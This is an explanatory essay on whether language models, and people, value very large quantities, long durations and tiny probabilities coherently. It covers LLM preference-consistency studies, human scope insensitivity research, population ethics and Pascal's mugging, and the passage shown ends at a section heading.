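# Do language models weigh very large numbers, very long times and extreme probabilities coherently?

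## What does it mean to weigh very large numbers coherently?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from enormous collections of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train them further on people's feedback, which turns them into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these assistants for facts and code, and also ask them to judge how good or bad an outcome is, or which of two outcomes is better. Researchers have started to check whether a model's value judgments are consistent with one another. Most of their experiments use modest quantities, such as a few pounds or the price of a hotel room. There is much less evidence about how models judge billions of beings, millions of years or chances of one in a billion.

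Suppose a model has to compare two plans. One cures 1,000 people of a painful disease, and the other cures 10 billion people of the same disease, which is more people than are alive today. It is easy to see that the second plan is better. But if it costs more or might fail, the model also needs to know how much better it is to cure ten million times as many people.

Scope sensitivity is the degree to which a judgment of value changes with the quantity at stake. A judgment is scope insensitive if it changes too little, or not at all, when the quantity changes greatly. Calling a change too small assumes that some amount would be right, and philosophers disagree about whether value should keep rising in proportion to the number of beings. But *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?*, an article on research ethics, points out that even people who refuse to add up benefits across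 individuals generally agree that the number affected matters.

### Getting a value judgment out of a model, and using it

The simplest method is forced choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. They showed each of 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer "A" or "B". They asked repeatedly, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

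Researchers can instead ask a model for a numerical rating. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had models rate how winning or losing a sum of money would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They used both separate evaluation, with one outcome per prompt, and joint evaluation, with all the outcomes side by side.

With stated payment, the model answers in dollars. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of a person's tastes and asked for the most that person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room.

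A judge is a model whose value judgments someone uses to score or choose outcomes. An optimizer is any process that searches for the plan or outcome a judge scores highest. Small systems that combine the two already exist. For example, Ford and colleagues describe LILO, which fits utilities to a language model's feedback and uses them to guide an automated search.

Some people have much larger versions in mind. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that people would soon be able to ask a successor of GPT-4 whether an outcome is good or bad, and use the answers as an adequate "human value function". He was careful to say that this would not make an AI care about the function; it would only supply one that could go into a machine. Earlier the same year Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, published a proposal subtitled *Building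 towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models* (2023). (Coherent extrapolated volition is, roughly, what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer.)

Barnett counts a model as adequate if it is about as good as an average human. That seems a reasonable standard for everyday moral questions, but much less so for the plan that cures 10 billion people, if average humans can't reliably grasp a number that large.

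### Utility functions, expected utility and exchange rates

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the preferred outcome of any two gets the higher number. For a finite list of outcomes, such a function exists whenever the preferences cover every pair and contain no cycles.

Suppose a judge prefers curing 1,000 people to curing 1, and curing 10 billion to curing 1,000. Assigning the three outcomes values of 1, 2 and 3 fits those preferences, and so does assigning them 1, 1,000 and 10 billion. Consistent choices between sure quantities of one good therefore show only that the judge prefers more to less. Measuring scope sensitivity also requires knowing how much better the judge considers the larger quantity. To learn that, a researcher has to use choices that involve either risk or a second good.

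The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A judge has the expected utility property if it values every gamble at its expected utility. For example, a judge might have to choose between curing 1,000 people for certain and a gamble that cures 10 billion with probability *p* and otherwise cures 1. If its utility is proportional to the number cured, it should be indifferent when *p* is about one in ten million. A second judge's utility might instead grow with the logarithm of the number cured, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Its utilities for 1, 1,000 and 10 billion cures are then 0, 3 and 10, and it should be indifferent at *p* = 0.3. Both judges rank certain outcomes in the same order, but the values of *p* at which they are indifferent differ by a factor of about three million.

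Preferences between gambles fix the utility numbers except for the choice of zero and unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in their zero and unit. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) relies on this result of von Neumann and Morgenstern. A judge that refused the gamble at every *p* below 1 would have no such utility function. It would violate continuity, one of the four axioms in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026). Continuity requires some mixture of the better and worse results to be exactly as good as the one in between.

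An exchange rate is how many units of one good a set of choices treats as equal in value to one unit of another. If a judge is indifferent between preventing 1 case of blindness and preventing 50 broken legs, the rate is 50. Mazeika and colleagues get such rates by fitting, for each good X, the curve

U<sub>X</sub>(N) = a<sub>X</sub> ln(N) + b<sub>X</sub>

and reading off which quantities of two goods have equal utility. If two goods share the same slope *a*, the rate between them is constant at every scale. If the slopes differ, it drifts. Suppose X has slope 2, Y has slope 1, and one X is worth one Y. Then 10 X are worth 100 Y, and 10 billion X are worth 10<sup>20</sup> Y, or 10 billion Y apiece. (The slopes are invented.) A rate that looks sensible for ten units can be absurd for ten billion, and nothing in the small-scale choices need look odd.

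### Six tests of coherence

Nobody has an answer key for how much better the 10-billion plan is. What researchers can do is check a judge's answers against each other:

1. More of a good is not worse. Economists call this monotonicity. A judge that scores 10 billion cures below 9 billion fails.
2. A larger good that contains a smaller one is worth at least as much. This is a case of dominance, the requirement that an option at least as good in every respect, and better in one, is never valued less. Curing everyone in Africa and Asia contains curing everyone in Asia, whether or not the description mentions a number.
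3. Preferences do not run in circles. If A beats B and B beats C, then C does not beat A. This is transitivity.
4. Exchange rates multiply consistently. If 1 case of blindness equals 50 broken legs, and 50 broken legs equal 2,000 colds, then 1 case of blindness equals 2,000 colds. The middle quantities have to match, since a rate found for one broken leg need not hold for 50.
5. Equivalent descriptions get the same answer. "10 billion" and "10,000 million" are the same number, and swapping options A and B changes nothing of substance.
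6. A whole is valued consistently with its parts. The gain in value from 1,000 cures to 1 million, plus the gain from 1 million to 10 billion, equals the gain from 1,000 to 10 billion. This doesn't require the second million cures to be worth as much as the first million.

At first sight, models are fairly good at avoiding circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples of outcomes and found that the probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted one utility ranking per topic to the choices of seven newer models, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

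Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether a single noisy ranking could explain a model's choices. If it could, then whenever the model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. They asked seven open-weight models to choose between every pair of items in sets of 50, using four wordings and both orders. For nearly every combination of model and dataset, the violations were too large to be explained by any single ranking with independent noise. For example, when asked whom a runaway car should kill, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and, strongly, the old woman over the athlete. They propose that a model holds a mixture of several orderings, each consistent by itself, which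 can produce circular choices in the same way that a vote among people with consistent preferences can.

These results are compatible. A single ranking can predict most choices even when its errors follow a pattern, and the models that Chawla and colleagues tested were fairly small. The pattern would matter to an optimizer because averaging over repeated samples does not remove it.

Getting the order right is also a much weaker requirement than getting the amounts right, which Ford and colleagues tested. Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay at most $300 for one flight and $400 for another, and the listed prices are $250 and $330. The surpluses are $50 and $70. If asked directly how much the second flight's price could rise before the traveller had no preference between the two, the model should answer $20. Ford and colleagues asked six models both kinds of question, 15 times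 each. For every model, they could reject the hypothesis that all the answers came from one set of dollar values. The best-fitting values missed by 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. In 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

They also ran the sixth test, comparing a direct answer with the sum of answers along a path of intermediate offers. The mismatches were generally smaller. But when they cut a change into 8 or 16 steps instead of 2, the average mismatch was larger for every model. They used only four such paths and warn against inferring a scaling law from them. The result is still a little worrying for anyone who hopes to get from 1,000 people to 10 billion by small, easy comparisons.

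### No response, a weak response and a noisy one

Suppose three judges rate plans to cure 1,000 people, 1 million people and 10 billion people on the −50 to +50 scale. The first rates every plan 45, so the quantity has no effect on the answer. The second gives 15, 30 and 50, which fits a logarithmic valuation that some philosophers might defend. The third rates the 10-billion plan 20 on Monday and 48 on Tuesday. These patterns call for different remedies, though all three are easily described as being "bad with big numbers".

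Noise is the easiest to isolate. Ford and colleagues treat each answer as the sum of the value implied by the best-fitting utility function, a persistent discrepancy, and a random error that averages to zero. Averaging over more calls shrinks the random error but not the discrepancy.

Noise can also pass for a weak response, at least in forced-choice data. Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome's utility a mean μ and a spread σ, and model the chance of choosing x over y as

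P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The gap between two means counts only relative to the spread. So if an analyst puts two judges on a common scale of spread, the more erratic judge comes out with the flatter value curve, even if both respond to quantity in the same way underneath.

Distinguishing a weak response to quantity from none requires fitting a curve to the ratings. Marks and Vollberg used a curve that raises the amount of money to a power, the curvature exponent. An exponent of 1 means ratings are proportional to the amount, and anything below 1 means diminishing sensitivity. For nine models rating each amount separately, the exponents ran from 0.01 to 0.37, compared with a standard human estimate of 0.88 taken from choices. The amounts ran from £0.20 to £12, a sixtyfold range, so at an exponent of 0.37 the largest gain rates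 about 4.5 times as high as the smallest. At 0.01 it rates only about 4% higher, which is hard to distinguish from no response. When two of the models rated all the amounts in one prompt, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. A flat set of separate ratings is therefore weak evidence that a model can't respond to quantity, since the model may only have lacked other amounts to compare with.

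Using those curves to compare 1,000 cures with 10 billion is pure extrapolation, because they describe feelings about small sums of money. If they did apply, an exponent of 0.37 would make the larger plan about 390 times as good as the smaller one, and an exponent of 0.01 would make it about 1.2 times as good.

### Coherent answers can still be wrong

A judge with an exponent of 0.01 could pass all six tests. So could a judge that counts only left-handed people, provided it counts them consistently. Passing is necessary for trusting a judge and falls well short of sufficient, a point that Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, bring over from the economics of survey answers. Failing is more informative. If two ways of asking for the same quantity disagree, at least one of the answers is off, and nobody needs to know the true value to see it. (This assumes that the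 preferences in question fit a utility function to begin with, and human preferences don't always.)

### What lies beyond human experience

The limit of human experience is not sharp, and it shifts with familiarity. *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception* treats a million as arguably within that limit, since people deal with house prices. When students in that study placed numbers on a line, they missed by an average of about 12 millimetres at the million scale and about 23 at the billion scale. *Estimating Large Numbers* (Landy and colleagues, 2013) found that about half of the American adults tested spaced large numbers correctly. Nearly all the others put 1 million about halfway between 1 thousand and 1 billion, when it belongs very close to 1 thousand. For numbers of beings, then, people start to have difficulty somewhere around the billions, and a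 plan for 10 billion people is past that point.

People also find very short and very long durations hard to reason about. No one has lived through ten thousand years. Resnick and colleagues give nanoseconds and geologic time as examples in *Dealing with Big Numbers*.

A person can learn what a one-in-ten chance is like by taking it repeatedly, but a one-in-a-billion chance is too small to learn that way. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told participants the odds of a serious accident at a chemical plant. They concluded that people needed fairly rich context, such as comparisons with deaths in car accidents, to tell a safer plant from a more dangerous one.

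## How do people value large numbers, and when is it a mistake?

If a judge only has to be as good as an average human, as Barnett proposed, it matters how well average humans value large quantities. Psychologists and economists have studied this since the 1980s, mostly by asking people what they would pay to protect nature or which efforts to save lives they would fund. The answers often barely change when the quantity grows tenfold or a hundredfold. Only some of this insensitivity is a mistake on every view of what matters.

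### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known experiment came out of a legal dispute. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and Exxon expected claims for damage to wildlife and places that most Americans would never see. These have no market price, so economists use contingent valuation, a survey method in which people state how much they would pay to protect something. Exxon paid Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to study whether the method gives accurate answers. Exxon stood to gain if the method failed, though Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, later wrote that the team chose its questions without pressure from the company.

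Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, told shoppers at two malls near Atlanta about migratory waterfowl that die after landing in uncovered ponds of waste oil. They asked the most each household would pay per year, through higher prices, for wire nets over the ponds. One group read that the nets would save about 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. After data cleaning, each group had 281 to 288 answers. The mean amounts were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

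If payment rose as a power of the number of birds, those means would give an exponent of about 0.02. Individual answers varied a lot, with standard deviations of $132 to $187, so the true mean for 200,000 birds could plausibly be about 45% higher than the mean for 2,000, but the exponent would still be below 0.1.

Desvousges later recalled that he had expected the survey to pass. In 1993 a panel of experts set up by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported on whether such surveys are reliable. By Desvousges's account, the bird study figured prominently in the panel's decision to require a scope test, in which researchers tell independent samples of people about different amounts of damage and check whether the amount they say they would pay changes.

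A survey can pass a scope test even when its answers change far less than in proportion to the quantity being valued. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) collects results from several surveys. The table below shows three of them with the bird study, and its last column gives the exponent that each pair of ratios implies.

| What people paid for | Increase in quantity | Increase in payment | Implied exponent |
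|---|---|---|---|
| Saving birds from oil ponds | 100 times | 10% | 0.02 |
| Protecting wilderness areas | 57 times | 28% | 0.06 |
| Preventing non-fatal road injuries | 3 times | 29% | 0.23 |
| Reducing deaths from chlorinated water | about 600 times | about 300% | 0.22 |

Two points can't establish the shape of a curve, so the exponents are only a common yardstick.

### Lives saved as a share of lives at risk

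When valuing birds, people gave too little weight to an important number. In experiments on rescues, they also gave a lot of weight to a number that was arguably irrelevant.

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) told 162 students about a plane with water-purification equipment that could keep about 1,500 disease victims alive each day in a refugee camp. The plane would meet 45% of the need for clean water in a camp of 11,000 people and 2% in a camp of 250,000. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit at 6.46 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. They chose to send the plane 93% of the time when the camp was small and 59% of the time when it was large. The analysis left out students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.

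In another of the experiments, 165 students decided how many lives a medical treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65% required more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median requirement was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. A person with those two requirements would fund a treatment that saves 9,000 people from the first disease but refuse one that saves 90,000 from the second. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, and their median was 100.

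Slovic calls the general pattern psychic numbing, which means that concern for each life shrinks as the number of lives in danger grows. He and his co-authors looked for practical reasons people might have to avoid large camps, such as riots over scarce water or a higher risk of reinfection. In an earlier experiment with 54 students, one mentioned riots and seven mentioned contagion, but several of those seven thought contagion was a reason to favour the large camp.

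### Prospect theory's value curve

The usual mathematical description of numbing comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose under risk. In this theory people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, and each further unit matters less than the one before. A gain of *x* has the value

v(x) = x<sup>0.88</sup>

where 0.88 is the standard human exponent. Losses follow a curve of the same shape, but a steeper one.

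Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues compare a rescue that cuts the deaths in a tragedy from 2,000 to 1,000 with one that cuts them from 99,000 to 98,000. If people count deaths as losses from zero, the first rescue is worth 2,000<sup>0.88</sup> − 1,000<sup>0.88</sup>, or about 367, and the second is worth 99,000<sup>0.88</sup> − 98,000<sup>0.88</sup>, or about 221. (The extra steepness for losses multiplies both figures equally.) Each rescue saves 1,000 people, but the first comes out about 1.7 times as valuable.

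If people instead count survivors as gains from zero, both rescues are worth 1,000<sup>0.88</sup>, so changing only the starting point removes the difference. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) concludes that the curve shows a profound incoherence in how people value lives.

Numbing can be much stronger than it is at an exponent of 0.88. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged the size of wars from their death tolls, and their judgments fit an exponent of 0.32. At that exponent, a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues write "three times", which would need an exponent of 0.5.) With an exponent of 0.32, the rescue from the smaller tragedy would be worth about 18 times as much as the rescue from the larger one.

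### Four explanations for flat answers

The simplest explanation is that people's perception of large numbers is compressed, so 200,000 doesn't seem a hundred times as large as 2,000. But compression at the measured strengths would still raise payments noticeably. If people would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, they would pay about $4,600 for 200,000 with an exponent of 0.88, or about $350 with an exponent of 0.32. The actual figure was $88. The compression also depends heavily on wording. When the researchers in the war experiments gave the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose from 0.32 to 0.99.

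A fixed mental budget is another possible explanation, but an unlikely one. If people set aside a certain sum for good causes and offered it whatever the number of birds, quantity should matter more when an answer costs nothing. In unpublished research by Kahneman and Ritov on declining animal populations, some respondents rated how important each decline was, and others said how much of a $40 contribution they would divert to the species. Both groups responded to the size of the decline in the same way. A real shortage of money is even less likely to be the cause, since the sums in most of these surveys are small.

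In *Valuing public goods*, Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) proposed that people are buying moral satisfaction, which economists often call a warm glow. Giving to a good cause feels good, and the feeling needn't grow with the amount of good done. Their evidence was the embedding effect, in which people offer much less for something when they value it as part of a larger whole. In a similar study by Kemp and Maxwell, people offered $85 for protection from oil spills off Alaska when they considered it alone, but $0.29 when they first chose a sum for environmental programmes in general and then divided it up.

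If people are buying satisfaction, their payments should follow the satisfaction they expect. Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, had museum visitors judge 37 public problems, and the rankings by payment and by expected satisfaction correlated at 0.84. But payment correlated just as strongly with political support for the programmes, so satisfaction had no special role. The correlations are also between group averages and needn't hold for individuals, as Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge, crediting Nickerson (1995), *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*. A better test is whether embedding occurs where nobody would expect a warm glow. Bishop (2018) reports that it occurs with private goods too, including in experiments with real transactions, so warm glow can't be the general explanation, though it may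 contribute to some flat answers.

Kahneman and colleagues think people judge by a typical image. A reader of the bird survey pictures one exhausted bird covered in oil and reacts to the picture. The number of birds isn't in the picture, so it has little effect unless something draws attention to it. When people notice the number, they seem to treat it as one more feature of the case. In the research on declining populations, a larger decline raised concern by about the same amount for popular and unpopular species. If people were adding up the value of the animals lost, the increase should have been larger for popular species.

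The same habit appears in judgments of pain, where neither a limited budget nor the warm glow of giving could explain it. People remember a painful episode by something like a typical moment and neglect how long it lasted, so adding a period of milder pain at the end can make the whole episode seem less bad, even though it contains all the original pain and more.

Baron and Greene (1996) ran 11 experiments for *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, and the results were generally inconsistent with both warm glow and budget constraints. In one, a tenfold change in the number of lives saved did not affect how much people would pay. Baron and Greene favour prominence as the explanation, meaning roughly that the kind of good stands out more than its amount. This is close to the typical-image account, which seems the best supported of the four, though several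 causes could easily be at work at once.

### Why comparison makes people more sensitive

In separate evaluation, people supply their own comparison, usually with other things of the same kind. They call a subcompact car small and a bald eagle big because they compare the car with other cars and the eagle with other birds. Kahneman and colleagues asked 100 museum visitors to rate the importance of two problems: damage to coral reefs from cyanide fishing, and rising rates of multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly. Visitors who saw the reef problem first rated it 3.78, and those who saw myeloma first rated it 3.24. When each problem came second, the order reversed, with myeloma at 4.26 and the reefs at 3.62. On their own, the reefs seem like a serious ecological problem and myeloma like a fairly minor public health problem, but people who have both in mind have to weigh health against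 ecology.

Large numbers are also hard to judge in isolation. Someone who reads only that 20,000 birds die each year can't tell whether that is many or few. The answer becomes clear when they see 2,000 and 200,000 as well. Marks and Vollberg found a similar change in two language models when they put all the amounts in one prompt.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found much less numbing when they put the options side by side. They asked the students who had set minimum requirements for each disease to rank three treatments, which would save 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 lives. The treatment that saved 10,000 people would save 67% of its disease's victims, and the one that saved 20,000 would save 7%. More than 60% of the students ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and about 16% ranked them by the share of victims saved. (These figures are approximate, because the percentages in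 the paper add up to more than 100.) The side-by-side comparison may not be the only reason for the change, because the students also now knew how many people each treatment would save. Before, they had known only how many people each disease killed.

Joint evaluation can also give the wrong answer. When people see several quantities together, they learn that quantity is supposed to matter, and they may adjust their answers without a settled view of how much it should matter. Boyle notes that surveys offering a choice between different levels of damage show more sensitivity to scope, but may overstate what people would really pay by more than the older surveys did.

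### In defence of the respondents

Richard Carson and other supporters of contingent valuation blame many flat results on poor surveys. In their study of chlorinated water, Carson and Mitchell found the fourfold rise in payment shown above, which would pass a scope test. Carson and others found that people would pay more to restore two bird species and two fish species near Los Angeles than to restore the fish alone. Kahneman and colleagues object that the birds were peregrine falcons and bald eagles while the fish were obscure, so people may simply have reacted to the most appealing species on each list.

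Boyle argues that a scope test with independent samples sets a stricter standard than anyone applies to ordinary purchases. Shoppers can see the alternatives and compare them. In the test, each person sees only one quantity, yet different people's answers must be consistent with each other.

The bird survey also gave people some reasons to answer similarly however many birds had died. It described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the 8.5 million waterfowl in the region, and the first two phrases hardly differ. The remedy in all three versions was to put nets over the ponds. Desvousges and colleagues had noticed in early trials that people often tried to estimate what a policy would cost, so they added a sentence to discourage this. Anyone who still thought about the price of nets had little reason to give a higher answer for more birds.

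Respondents may also doubt that a programme will do what the survey promises. While preparing a companion survey on oil spills, the team found that people didn't believe a programme could eliminate all the damage. If people doubt large promises more than small ones, their payments will rise less with the size of the promise than their values do. In the bird survey, though, respondents who doubted that the nets would make much difference to the population did not pay significantly less than the others.

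Finally, a flat answer may reflect what a person actually values. Someone who cares about the survival of the waterfowl population, rather than about each bird, could reasonably see little difference between losing 0.02% of it and losing 0.2%. Such diminishing value would produce the same three averages as a failure to notice the number.

### Which answers are mistakes?

Some of these results are errors whatever people value, because they are conflicting answers to the same question. In the companion survey, Desvousges and colleagues asked some shoppers to name the most they would pay for a programme against oil spills, and asked others whether they would pay a stated price. When the price was $1,000 a year, 34% agreed, but only 3% of those who named their own figure gave one that high. Responses to war deaths conflict in the same way. The toll seemed to grow almost in proportion to the number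 of deaths when people read it per day, but far more slowly when they read it per war.

It is also an error to value a larger amount of a good thing less than a smaller amount. The description of the larger oil-spill programme included that of the smaller one word for word, but people who named their own figure offered more, on average, for the smaller programme. This could be chance, because different people answered the two versions and their answers varied widely. *Psychic Numbing and a Rational Arithmetic of Compassion*, from OSU Press, says that 200 endangered lives may sometimes feel less important than 100. A judgment based on that feeling would be incoherent, whether or not each additional life should count for less than the one before.

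The three bird averages are not a mistake in themselves, since equal payments are compatible with caring about the population. A follow-up question would settle whether they are a mistake. The economist Peter Diamond and his colleagues proposed an add-up test, which compares payments for a whole with payments for its parts. Someone who offers $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000 should offer only about $8 to save the other 198,000 once the first 2,000 are safe, apart from small effects of having less money left. If that person offers another $80, the similar payments came from how the question was asked and not from a belief that further birds matter less. Kahneman and colleagues note that polluters would welcome it if saving a few of Ontario's lakes really did satisfy the public's wish for clean lakes. The Alaskan figures of $85 and $0.29 clearly fail the add-up test.

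Whether it is a mistake to prefer rescuing a larger share of those at risk depends partly on one's theory of value. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues hold that each life has the same value, so the number of people left unsaved shouldn't matter. In a talk reported in The Psychologist, Slovic allowed one alternative, that very large losses count for more because they threaten the survival of a group. Numbing has the opposite effect, since people give each life less weight as the numbers grow. A person could still consistently prefer to save people in a small camp over the same number in a large one if they thought that ending a crisis had some value of its own. But in the experiment with 54 students, 22 said that saving 4,500 people in the large camp was neither better nor worse than saving 4,500 in the small one. When these 22 compared each rescue with a road or jobs programme, they still rated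 the small-camp rescue higher on average, although with so few people the difference fell just short of statistical significance. If the difference is real, they were mistaken by their own stated view that the two rescues were equally good.

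## Should value keep rising in proportion to the number of beings?

People who would pay almost the same amount to save far more birds may believe that the extra birds add little value, but it is harder to believe this about extra human lives. In the plan to cure 10 billion people, the last billion gain as much as the first billion. Yet philosophers disagree about whether the value of an outcome should keep rising in proportion to the number of people, and every answer they have defended has unwelcome results once the numbers are large enough.

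### Four positions

On the proportional view, curing ten million times as many people is ten million times as good. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives the main argument for this view, which is that an extra life is worth the same however many identical lives already exist. Because each person adds a fixed amount of value, a judge can also compare two plans without knowing how many people live in places that neither plan affects.

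On the diminishing view, each additional person adds value, but less than the one before. Thomas Hurka defended a version of this view in *Value and Population Size* (1983). Choices under risk offer some support for it. Suppose one plan is certain to save 1 million people, and another has a 1% chance of saving 200 million. The gamble saves twice as many on average, but many people would still choose the certain rescue. Diminishing value would explain that choice, but so would risk aversion. Beckstead and Thomas point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) that a person can be averse to risk and still believe that value has no limit. We therefore couldn't tell from a judge's choices between gambles which attitude it had.

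A third view puts a ceiling on value, which an outcome can approach but never pass. It appeals mainly because it rules out sacrificing a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that there is a ceiling even on the value of extra years of happy life, and they find a ceiling least plausible for suffering, since further years of misery don't seem to become less bad.

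John Taurek argued against adding up different people's losses in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his example, six people need a drug to survive. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need only a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance. If the five die, no one loses more than one life, so he denies that their deaths add up to a larger loss that the rescuer must prevent.

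T. M. Scanlon also compares people's complaints one at a time in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), but he thinks rescuers should save the larger group. With one person on each side, the claims balance. If a second person joins one side and the rescuers still toss a coin, they have given that person's life no weight. But Scanlon does not let small complaints add up to outweigh a large one. In his example, fallen equipment is giving Jones, a technician at a television station, painful shocks, and freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon would free him no matter how many people were watching.

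Alex Voorhoeve developed this into a general rule, usually known as limited aggregation, in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). Claims add up only if each is strong enough relative to the strongest claim on the other side. Enough lost legs might outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. Harms of intermediate severity can make the rule's rankings circular. Suppose a lost finger counts against a lost leg, and a lost leg counts against a death, but a lost finger doesn't count against a death. Then enough lost fingers outweigh a thousand lost legs, a thousand lost legs outweigh one death, and one death outweighs any number of lost fingers. Voorhoeve accepts that the right choice can depend on which other options are available.

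### Barely good lives and dust specks

If value rises in proportion to the number of beings, then for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Derek Parfit drew attention to this result in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and called it the repugnant conclusion. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto, 2024) gives an example with small numbers. Ten people with a well-being of 10, a decent life, have a total of 100, while 101 people with a well-being of 1, barely surviving in poverty, have a total of 101.

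Judging by the average avoids this but has a worse result. Adding 100 people at level 1 to the original ten lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1, whose life is not worth living, lowers it only to 9. So judging by the average, it is better to add the one miserable person than the 100 others, a result philosophers call the sadistic conclusion.

A ceiling looks like a way out, but a ceiling on the value of total well-being changes nothing here. If value always rises with the total, however slowly, the population with the larger total still ranks higher. Such a ceiling affects only choices that involve risk or another good. Sakamoto therefore adds a second term:

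value = f(g(u<sub>1</sub>) + … + g(u<sub>n</sub>)) + (u<sub>1</sub> × … × u<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>

Each u is one person's well-being, g can give extra weight to the badly off, and f has a ceiling. The last term is the geometric mean, which Sakamoto sets to zero if anyone's well-being is zero or below. Suppose f runs from 0 to 5 for lives worth living. Then ten people at level 10 score above 10, and no number of people at level 1 can reach 6. But a billion people at level 10 and one person at level 0 score below 5, less than a single person at level 5 scores alone. Sakamoto acknowledges that adding one such person may greatly reduce the value. He also proves that, given some standard conditions, any rule that avoids both conclusions ranks some happy population as worse after one person at level 0 joins it, however much everyone else's life improves. Some philosophers would rather accept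 the repugnant conclusion. Sakamoto cites Zuber and colleagues (2021), who argue that avoiding it shouldn't be the main aim of population ethics.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, posed a similar problem about harms in a 2007 post, *Torture vs. Dust Specks*. He asked whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. The arrows are a notation for huge numbers. The number 3^^3 is 3<sup>27</sup>, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion layers. Yudkowsky thought the specks were worse.

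If a speck is bad at all, proportional value implies, as he concluded, that the specks are worse than the torture. A logarithmic curve implies the same, because taking the logarithm of 3^^^3 removes only one layer of its tower of exponents. A ceiling on total harm doesn't avoid this conclusion, for the same reason as before. Anyone who thinks the torture is worse has to put a separate ceiling on the badness of specks, or refuse to add them up against torture, as Scanlon and Voorhoeve would.

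Those answers are vulnerable to an argument made in small steps. It seems worse for a billion people to suffer slightly milder torture than for one person to suffer the original torture. It also seems worse for a billion times as many to suffer something slightly milder again, and so on down to the specks. Anyone who denies that enough specks are worse than the torture has to give up transitivity or find a step at which no number of the slightly milder harms is as bad as the harm before.

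### Pascal's mugging

If a judge values outcomes in proportion to the number of beings affected and weighs them by their probability, a large enough promise or threat can outweigh almost any doubt. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people, a number far larger than 3^^^3. In one formal account of Occam's razor, a hypothesis loses half its prior probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. A very short description can specify an enormous number, so the number at stake can grow far faster than the probability falls. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that reasoned this way, because it would have no instinct to dismiss the threat as absurd.

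Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, gives a version with ordinary arithmetic. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. He can therefore expect 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

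One reply is to lower the probability whenever the promise grows, which is sensible in most cases. Bostrom's Pascal does this when the mugger offers money. But as Yudkowsky points out in his follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), someone who always lowered the probability enough to cancel the promise would have to go on disbelieving the stranger even after seeing very strong evidence of his powers. Another reply is that paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as refusing. This works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal, because even a tiny difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 would determine whether to pay.

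The problem also arises without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour replaces the magic with research on threats to humanity's survival and on how much good the long-term future could contain.

### A thousand favourable trades

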